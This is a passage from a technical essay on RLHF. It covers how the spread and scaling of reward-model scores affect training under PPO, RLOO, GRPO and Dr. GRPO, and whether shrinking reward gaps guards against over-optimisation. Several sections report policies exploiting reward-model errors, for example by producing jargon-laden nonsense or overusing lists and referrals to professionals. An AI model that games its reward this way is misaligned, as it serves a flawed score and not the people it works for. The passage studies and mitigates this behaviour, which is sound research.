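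In their other, more relevant check, they trained one model on the amounts and another on plain choices with DPO, then compared each model's reward gaps with the amounts people gave for new pairs. The squared error was 56% smaller for the model trained on amounts. Some of that difference may come from units, since DPO's gaps are in log-odds and the amounts are not, but the result suggests that choices alone don't fully capture what people would pay for.

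Developers may not need to collect preference strength for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of direct ratings can keep the loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The number of ratings needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

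## How the spread and scaling of rewards affect learning

Compression can matter even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, because training may stop before reaching that policy. Bai and colleagues seem to have stopped well short of the optimum, and many developers make only a few passes over their prompts. The results of such runs depend heavily on how fast the policy learns.

### Why close scores slow training

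PPO, RLOO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights along the slope of the expected reward. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for every possible response. The slope with respect to the logit of response $y$ is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

A response's logit gets a large gradient only if the policy samples that response often and its reward is far from the average. If all the likely responses have about the same reward, every logit's gradient is close to zero, even when some rare response has a much higher reward.

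Reward variance measures this spread as the variance of the scores of responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. For the three equally likely responses scored 4, 2 and 0, the variance is 2.67. Compressing the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0 multiplies the variance by $c^2$, or 1/16, which reduces it to 0.17.

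Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Suppose a policy writes each of two ordinary answers 49.5% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.1 and 5 gives a variance of about 0.25. Another that scores them 0, 2 and 3 ranks them the same way but gives a variance of about 1.03. The first model's variance is lower, even though it puts the excellent answer much further ahead, because the policy rarely writes that answer.

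Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that a small spread of rewards also leads to a small gradient in real language models, where responses share weights. The size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, and a similar limit applies to PPO. Adam doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute little compared with the others.

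For many prompts in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, the pre-trained model's responses all scored about equally badly, and RL did little to improve them. Supervised fine-tuning before RL helped, because it changed which responses the model was likely to write. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

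### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, closed this gap. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by γ, with all rewards between −1 and 1. They prove that

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\big\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\big\}}{8\,L^2 J^2}\cdot \frac{1}{V_0^{1/3}}$$

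Here $V_0$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $J$ is an upper limit on how strongly the network's outputs react to a change in its weights. The minimum time doubles if the variance is reduced to an eighth, and grows tenfold if the variance is reduced to a thousandth.

The proof first bounds the gradient by separating responses whose score is within a threshold $h$ of the average from those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant responses have a total probability of at most $V/h^2$, where $V$ is the variance of the score, so they contribute little. The nearby responses may be common, but each contributes at most in proportion to $h$. Choosing $h$ proportional to $V^{1/3}$ balances the two parts, so the whole gradient is at most proportional to $V^{1/3}$.

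The next step limits how fast the variance can grow. Its rate of growth is at most $24L^2J^2\,V^{4/3}$, and solving that inequality gives

$$V(t) \;\le\; \frac{V_0}{\big(1 - 8L^2J^2\,V_0^{1/3}\,t\big)^3}$$

The right-hand side stays finite until $t$ approaches $1/(8L^2J^2V_0^{1/3})$, which explains the power of −1/3 in the theorem. (Strictly, $V$ is the variance of the reward minus the KL penalty. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and the two variances agree.)

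Until then, the weights change only slightly, so the policy produces nearly the same responses as before and the average of any bounded reward stays nearly the same. The theorem therefore applies to the true reward as well as the one used for training.

The theorem assumes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples and usually passes it through Adam. $J$ could also grow during training, which would weaken the bound. The constants are too loose to predict a number of steps, since $8L^2$ alone is about 2.1 million for responses of up to 512 tokens.

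The bound underestimates how much uniform compression slows training, even under its own assumptions. Without a KL penalty, shrinking every gap by a factor $c$ multiplies every gradient by $c$, so training takes $1/c$ times as long. For $c = 0.25$, training takes four times as long, but the theorem's minimum time rises only by a factor of 2.5.

Razin and colleagues then compare reward models for a simple policy with one logit per response. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and misorders the rest. These are extreme constructions, and they don't show that accurate reward models tend to train policies slowly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models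 train a policy quickly and others slowly.

### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of the language model Pythia-2.8B. They relabelled the comparisons in UltraFeedback with ArmoRM and used 80% of the data to train five reward models. These differed in how many of the training prompts had pairs of responses from the policy itself rather than from the dataset.

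They made a sixth reward model from ArmoRM itself by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the RL prompts. This kept the order of every pair but removed almost all separation on those prompts. They ran RLOO with each reward model for six epochs on the remaining UltraFeedback prompts, with a β of 0.05 and two sampled responses per prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
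|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The sixth model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could beat training on ArmoRM, even though success was measured by ArmoRM's scores. Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two gains.

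The early lead didn't last in longer runs with a learned reward model, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

The 0.98 correlation is partly a result of how the researchers measured gains. They used the reward model's own points, and at a given KL divergence the gain in those points grows roughly in proportion to the spread of the scores. The correlation with true reward doesn't have this problem, but 0.83 was the highest value they found. In three variations with a one-billion-parameter policy, it was 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26.

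They also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in training reward, but it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses. With Pythia-1B as the policy, it raised the training reward by 0.47 and the true reward by 0.11, while the reward model with the lowest variance raised them by 0.32 and 0.18. The reward model that gave the largest true gain differed between policies, as one would expect if variance depends on both the reward model and the policy.

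### Separation and scale

Uniform compression lowers the variance by a factor of $c^2$, so the theorem applies to it. The experiments don't test it, because the researchers removed differences in scale before training. For each reward model, they scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then normalized the rewards by subtracting the mean of all 5,000 scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Shrinking every gap to a quarter of its proper size would therefore have left the training scores unchanged. They also report that multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends in preliminary runs.

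After this rescaling, the scores have a total variance of 1, part of it within prompts and the rest between the prompts' averages. Only the spread within prompts affects what the policy learns. The variances in the table are roughly the share within prompts, which is 63% for the first reward model and 26% for ArmoRM.

A reward model can therefore have a low variance in this table because its scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. Suppose the scores on every prompt have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 5 to every response on half the prompts changes no preference between responses to the same prompt, but it raises the overall standard deviation to 2.7. Dividing by that number shrinks the score gaps between those responses to 37% of their original size.

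In an extra set of runs with the one-billion-parameter policy, Razin and colleagues instead divided rewards by the typical spread within prompts, which gave all the reward models the same average variance. The variance from the first method still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in training reward, almost as strong as before, although the differences between reward models should have shrunk if average variance alone determined the speed of learning. Its correlation with the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28.

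This suggests that overall scale matters little in such runs, which makes sense with Adam. How the spread varies across prompts probably matters more. The sixth reward model leaves half the prompts with almost no signal, an extreme case of reward gaps shrinking unevenly.

### Whitening and normalisation in PPO

Most RLHF code rescales some quantity during training. The effect on compression depends mainly on whether the rescaling happens before or after the KL penalty is applied.

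Whitening means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta's researchers did this to the reward model's scores when they trained the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, and subtracted the KL penalty afterwards. They gave stability and a proper balance with the penalty as their reasons. If all gaps shrink by the factor $c$, so does the standard deviation, and

$$\frac{c\,r - c\,m}{c\,s} = \frac{r-m}{s}$$

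where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct scores. Uniform compression disappears before the penalty enters, and β keeps its original strength.

After whitening, β no longer sets the trade-off between divergence and log-odds. If raters barely distinguish the responses in one dataset and feel strongly about those in another, whitening each set of scores makes the typical gap the same size in both. Whitening removes the scale from a perfectly calibrated reward model as well as from a compressed one. It doesn't correct uneven compression, because it divides every score in a set by the same number.

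Some PPO code divides rewards by a running standard deviation of recent scores. This also cancels $c$, but the divisor changes as the policy does. When the policy stops writing poor responses, its scores bunch together, so the divisor falls and the remaining gaps between scores are scaled up. If the standard deviation halves during a run, keeping β constant has the same effect as halving β under the original scaling.

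Many PPO implementations also whiten the advantages in each batch. The KL penalty is usually added to the per-token reward before this step, so whitening rescales the reward and penalty together. Suppose the correct score contributes 1 to an advantage and the penalty subtracts 0.1. With $c = 0.5$, the score contributes only 0.5, but the penalty still subtracts 0.1. Whitening may double both, to 1 and 0.2, which restores the size of the update but leaves the penalty twice as large relative to the score as it was without compression. Uniform compression therefore still acts like a larger β, although it no longer slows training much.

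### Adaptive KL control

Developers can also fix a target for the KL divergence and let β adjust, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their 2019 work on RLHF. After each update, their controller changed β by at most 2%, raising it if the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it if it was below.

If the reward model compresses all gaps, the policy drifts less far from the reference, so the controller keeps lowering β until the divergence reaches the target. With $c = 0.5$, β has to halve, which takes at least 34 updates. Once it has halved, the compression makes no difference at the optimum, just as when developers stop training at a chosen divergence. A very short run could end before then.

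### GRPO's division by the group's spread

GRPO goes further than whitening because it standardises the scores separately for each prompt. Three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.0816, so they give the same advantages.

The second set of scores could be a compressed version of the first, with $c = 0.1$, in which case GRPO has corrected an error. But they could be the right scores for another prompt, where people prefer the best response to the worst only 55% of the time instead of 88%. In that case, GRPO erases a true difference in preference strength. GRPO can't treat the two cases differently, because the scores are the same in both.

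*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, their advantages depend only on which one scored higher. The higher-scored response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their scores are.

For a prompt with only two possible responses, one can work out where this leads. If the policy writes the better response with probability $p$, a group of two contains one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the average push on the better response's log-odds comes to $p(1-p)$. A reward gap of exactly 1 would give the same push without the division. At a β of 1 and an even starting split, training therefore settles at 73% for the better response, whether people prefer it 51% or 99.9% of the time. (This assumes exact gradients and no clipping.)

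In GRPO, larger groups of samples move the policy further toward the better response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula for GRPO's expected update when every response gets one of two scores. For groups of eight, the formula gives the better response a probability of about 91% in the same example. The number of samples per prompt thus affects GRPO's final policy in much the same way as the reward gap affects RLOO's.

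Losing the scale of rewards can do harm even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example, answering medical questions directly helps by 0.5 on 95% of prompts and harms by 12 on the rest. Suppose the policy can't tell the safe prompts from the dangerous ones. The safe prompts outnumber the dangerous ones by 19 to 1, but RLOO still discourages direct answers because its advantages are 24 times as large on the dangerous prompts. GRPO encourages direct answers because its advantages are the same size on both kinds of prompt, so the more numerous safe prompts outweigh the dangerous ones.

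GRPO also amplifies noise. If a reward model scores three equally good responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, they get the same advantages as responses scored 0, 1 and 2. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. On reasoning tasks with a right-or-wrong checker, equally good answers all get the same reward and cause no update. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a group of equally good responses still produces a full-sized update.

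Razin and colleagues tested public reward models and repeated some of the runs with GRPO, which provides a check on how much the size of the gap between scores matters. They seem to have kept to two responses per prompt, in which case only the order of the two scores affects the GRPO update. If larger gaps explained why some reward models produced larger gains, GRPO should have evened out the gains.

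| Reward model, with Pythia-1B as the policy | Reward variance | Training-reward gain, RLOO | Training-reward gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The gains were almost the same with both methods, so the differences between reward models here must come from something else, such as how easily a policy can learn what each one rewards, or how spread out its scores are, since a wider spread makes a gain larger in points.

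### What Dr. GRPO changes

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", appeared in 2025 as a correction for reasoning training. It still subtracts the group's mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, GRPO also averages its loss over tokens in a way that dilutes the penalty for long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes this effect.

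The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a checker marks eight answers to a problem, and seven are right. The standard deviation is 0.33, and the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. *What Broke & Why* concludes that GRPO puts most weight on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

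Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's total update on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, and the size of Dr. GRPO's is proportional to its square. A group split seven to one gets an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO, if the gradients of right and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both groups. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore narrows the gap, but the evenly split group still gets the larger update.

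The same researchers estimate that, on a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises the combined share of the gradient due to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This can be useful, as in a small simulated training run where GRPO made progress on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled.

With a reward model, the choice also decides whether preference strength counts at all. Suppose the responses in a group of $G$ take only two scores, a gap of Δ apart, and $k$ of them have the higher one. Following the same proof, the size of the update is proportional to

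$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\;\text{(GRPO)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\cdot\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\;\;\text{(Dr. GRPO)}$$

Only the second expression contains the gap. Dropping the division lets strong preferences count for more than weak ones and makes training sensitive to compression again. Dr. GRPO turns scores of 0, 1 and 2 into advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 into advantages of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Bay and Yearick show that these are RLOO's advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, so the two methods use the scores in the same way apart from this constant and the handling of the KL term.

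### Uniform compression under each procedure

The table below assumes that all gaps shrink by the same factor $c$, that β is positive and that the learning rate stays the same. All procedures except the first use Adam.

| Procedure | Where the KL term sits | Effect on the optimum | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent on raw scores | In the objective, next to the raw score | Same as raising β to β/c | Slower, because the reward's gradient shrinks by c |
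| RLOO | Subtracted from the score before the baseline | Same as raising β to β/c | Very little |
| PPO with raw scores and whitened advantages | In the per-token reward, before whitening | Same as raising β to β/c | Very little |
| PPO with whitened scores, as for Llama 2 | Subtracted after the scores are whitened | None | None |
| PPO with raw scores and adaptive KL control | In the per-token reward, with a β that adjusts | None once the divergence reaches its target | Slower until β has adjusted |
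| Dr. GRPO | Separate term in the loss, if used | Same as raising β to β/c | Very little |
| GRPO | Separate term in the loss | None | None |

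## Whether smaller gaps protect against over-optimisation

Where uniform compression acts like a larger β, it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which might be an advantage. Every learned reward contains errors, so training favours responses with mistakenly high scores as well as good ones. Smaller gaps mean less optimisation at a given β, so the policy should exploit fewer of those errors. If this argument is right, a reward model that makes gaps too small is safer than one that makes them too large.

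### How true quality rises and falls

Over-optimisation means training so far on the learned reward that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

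Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted to each reward model and method. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. With larger reward models, $b$ was smaller, so the gold score peaked higher.

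The RL curve peaks at distance $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. A policy at $x$ times that distance achieves a fraction $x(1-\ln x)$ of the peak gain. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policy's $d$ is proportional to the optimisation pressure, so halving every gap halves $d$. The table shows the effect of halving the gaps on four runs that differ in how far the policy would have moved with the correct gaps.

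| Distance with correct gaps, relative to the peak | Gain with correct gaps, as a share of the peak gain | Gain with halved gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 100% |
| 4 | −155% | 61% |

The argument for smaller gaps has some merit. If β is right for a calibrated model, halving the gaps reduces the gain by 15%, while doubling them reduces it by 39%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore err towards less optimisation. But doubling β has the same effect as halving the gaps, and the developer then knows how large the safety margin is.

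Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. The penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, compressing the reward gaps makes the policy diverge less but doesn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Compression doesn't always reduce optimisation, either. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. The researchers rescaled the small models' scores only after the experiments, and say that doing it beforehand would probably have made no difference to RL, because Adam cancels the scale. Whitened scores and GRPO do so even with a penalty. (With plain gradient ascent, smaller gaps slow learning, so a short run might end before the peak.)

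The basic pattern has held up since 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same RL curve to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The RL curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $s$, and a policy learns about them only through $M$ comparisons. If the policy may diverge by at most $K$ nats, its gain in true reward is at most

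$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising. A hundredfold increase in data raises that limit by only about ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an R² of 0.992. The data hardly distinguish this from $\log M$, which had an R² of 0.990, but $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse, at 0.803. The researchers got these results from best-of-N sampling and from reweighting sampled responses, without training any policies.

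The useful amount of optimisation thus depends on how much information the comparisons provide, but the compression of reward gaps doesn't necessarily change with it. Label smoothing at 5% sets the same target gap whether a dataset has 3,000 comparisons or 300,000, although much more caution is needed with the smaller dataset.

### How much a noisy gap should shrink

There is also a statistical reason to make gaps smaller. Suppose a measured gap is the true gap plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Then

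$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true gap} \mid \text{measured gap}] = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}} \times \text{measured gap}$$

where the $V$s are variances. If the two variances are equal, the best estimate is half the measured gap. A measured gap of 2 is more likely to have an error in its favour than against it, and on average only 1 point of it is real. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, and it applies to other noisy measurements too, such as one rater's statements of preference strength.

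Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for scores and conclude that if independent noise of this kind were the only error, the true reward would still rise whenever the measured reward rose, just by less. Such noise can make a policy worse than its measured reward suggests, but it can't produce the falling part of the curve, so something else must go wrong at high scores.

A calibrated reward model has already applied this shrinkage on data like its training data. Suppose the training data suggests a gap of 2 for a group of pairs, but the true gaps average 1. A model that uses the gap of 2 predicts an 88% win rate and will have a higher loss on new comparisons than one that predicts the observed rate. The calibrated gap is slightly below 1 because the true gaps vary. If their variance is 1, people choose the favoured response about 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.83.

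An under-confident reward model shrinks the gaps between its scores again, and Aouad and colleagues show why this can be unnecessary. In their setting, if each response's score is its average true reward given everything the comparisons reveal, then any policy's expected score equals its expected true reward, however strongly the policy favours high scores. There is then no systematic overestimate to correct, and further shrinkage only limits the policy's improvement. But this result requires the scores to be right on average for every response the policy might write, and a calibration test on held-out comparisons covers only responses like those in the dataset.

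Extra shrinkage can help if errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Suppose reward gaps between familiar responses are correct, but gaps involving unfamiliar ones contain independent error with the same variance as the correct gaps. The unfamiliar gaps should then be halved and the familiar ones left alone. A model that halves every gap (c = 0.5) shrinks the unfamiliar gaps by the right amount but makes the familiar ones half as large as they should be.

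Bai and colleagues found evidence that reward-model errors grow during training. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies of seven sizes on the scores of the first "train" model and checked them with the second "test" model. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the train model's average score for the policy was higher than the test model's.

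Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference reflects errors specific to the train model, which the policy had learned to exploit. The test doesn't detect errors that both models share, so the true overestimate may be larger. Larger reward models were more robust.

The researchers also found that calibration got worse at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. A reward model can therefore be slightly under-confident on held-out comparisons and over-confident about responses a trained policy writes. To address this, they collected new comparisons from their best policies and retrained the reward model roughly every week. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on such data.

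An earlier stage of the same project shows the limits of uniform shrinkage. Many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Smaller gaps would have reduced the over-optimisation but made the under-optimisation worse. The researchers had more success when they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

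### Flattening only the highest scores

If errors are worst at high scores, one can compress only the gaps there. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score with

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference response that is good enough for the prompt. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, so $u$ is the log-probability of being good. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy then writes responses in the proportions in which the original model would have written them, given that they are good.

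In one example, two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies them by 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ without the logarithm. The reward is the predicted probability that the policy's response beats one from the reference policy, averaged over one or more reference responses, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The next table shows how much a policy gains under each scheme by improving a response by 2 points, depending on where that response starts relative to the reference response.

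| Improvement | Raw score | All gaps × 0.25 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Uniform compression still rewards the three improvements equally. Both transformations nearly eliminate the reward for the last improvement, and the log-sigmoid keeps almost all of the reward for repairing a bad answer.

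This changes how strongly training favours an error. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time, a mediocre one 49.9% of the time, and nonsense full of technical terms 0.1% of the time. Fu and colleagues found nonsense of this kind in their own runs. The reward model scores the mediocre answer 0, the good one 2 and the nonsense 6, and the mediocre answer is the reference response. For a fair comparison, we choose β for the log-sigmoid so that the final ratio of good to mediocre answers is the same as with raw scores.

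| Reward | β | Good | Mediocre | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | 80% | 11% | 8.8% |
| Halved gaps | 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.28 | 88% | 12% | 0.3% |

Halving the gaps makes nonsense rarer but more than doubles the share of mediocre answers. If developers divide β by five, nonsense rises to almost 100% of answers with raw scores, 98% with halved gaps and 1.8% with the log-sigmoid. Nonsense still scores highest under the log-sigmoid, so it would eventually dominate the output if β kept falling.

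Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and the reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal. Two judges, a larger reward model and a prompted language model, preferred the policies trained on transformed scores at every level of KL divergence.

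Comparing the policies at equal divergence rules out the explanation that the transformed reward simply caused less optimisation. The transformed reward needed a smaller KL coefficient to reach the same divergence. Uniform compression should give no advantage in such a comparison. The policies trained on the transformed reward produced fewer very high scores and fewer very low ones. They also made less use of lists and of advice to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overvalued. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference score for each prompt did worse than using raw scores.

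Adding transformed scores also changes how helpfulness and harmlessness trade off. Suppose one response beats its references 90% of the time on both qualities, and another wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed scores corresponds to multiplying the win probabilities, which favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81, against 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45). This treats the product as the probability that a response is good in both ways, which assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given response.

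In the experiments on both qualities, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, even with best-of-N sampling and at low divergence. Policies have little chance to exploit reward-model errors in those settings, so much of the gain seems to come from balancing the two qualities. Protection from over-optimisation became important at high divergence.

Fu and colleagues compared several treatments by training a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by another language model.

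| Treatment | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Raw scores from a reward model trained with regularisation | 0% |
| Scores whitened with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Scores clipped to one running standard deviation around the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Scores divided by their running range | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Dividing scores by their range, the second-best treatment in the table, is the best evidence that shrinking all gaps can protect a policy. It puts every score between 0 and 1 without shrinking the gaps between high scores more than the others. If the scores spanned 20 points, this would act like raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. In separate runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate, as did capping the reward. The original KL penalty was evidently too weak for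 this reward model.

All the treatments in the table used the same coefficient, so the table can't separate how much of the sigmoid's success comes from its shape and how much from its small scale. Results from a second pass over the data point to the shape, because the win rate fell for the policy trained on range-scaled scores but stayed fairly stable for the one trained with the sigmoid.

GRPO cancels uniform rescaling of rewards, so any benefit from applying a sigmoid has to come from the sigmoid's shape. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores, while the sigmoid run ended near 0.62. But with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

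The poor result for the log-sigmoid seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who compared many KL coefficients rather than a single small one. Fu and colleagues also say that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so developers needn't stop training at exactly the right moment.

Flattening the bottom of the scale can also reward a harmful habit. The earlier habit of answering medical questions directly has an average true effect of −0.125. With the cautious answer as the reference, the sigmoid changes this average to about +0.09 and so rewards the habit, because it subtracts at most 0.5 for even the most dangerous answer. The cap from random label errors rewarded the habit in the same way. The log-sigmoid changes the average to about −0.36, which discourages the habit more strongly than the raw score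 does.

Both transformations treat σ of a score difference as a real probability, so they work as intended only if the reward model is calibrated. With c = 0.5, the log-sigmoid gives about three times as much reward as it should for improving a response that is already 4 points above the reference, and less than half as much as it should for improving one that is 4 points below. Accidental compression therefore weakens this kind of protection against over-optimisation.

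### Errors with heavy tails

The argument assumes that a KL penalty limits how much error a policy can exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. It shows that the assumption can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

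Suppose the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. If fine-tuning makes the policy produce such responses once in a thousand, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.01 nats. If the errors had a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a divergence of about 50,000 nats.

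"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility isn't, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while being no better than that model. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training would find them depends on how it proceeds. Shrinking all reward gaps by the same factor does not prevent this failure, because a heavy-tailed error multiplied by 0.5 is still heavy-tailed. A bounded reward does prevent it.

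If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility provably grows without limit as the KL penalty coefficient β approaches zero. Compressing the reward gaps then only delays this improvement, because there is no over-optimisation to prevent.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The shape of the distribution was ambiguous for random strings of tokens.

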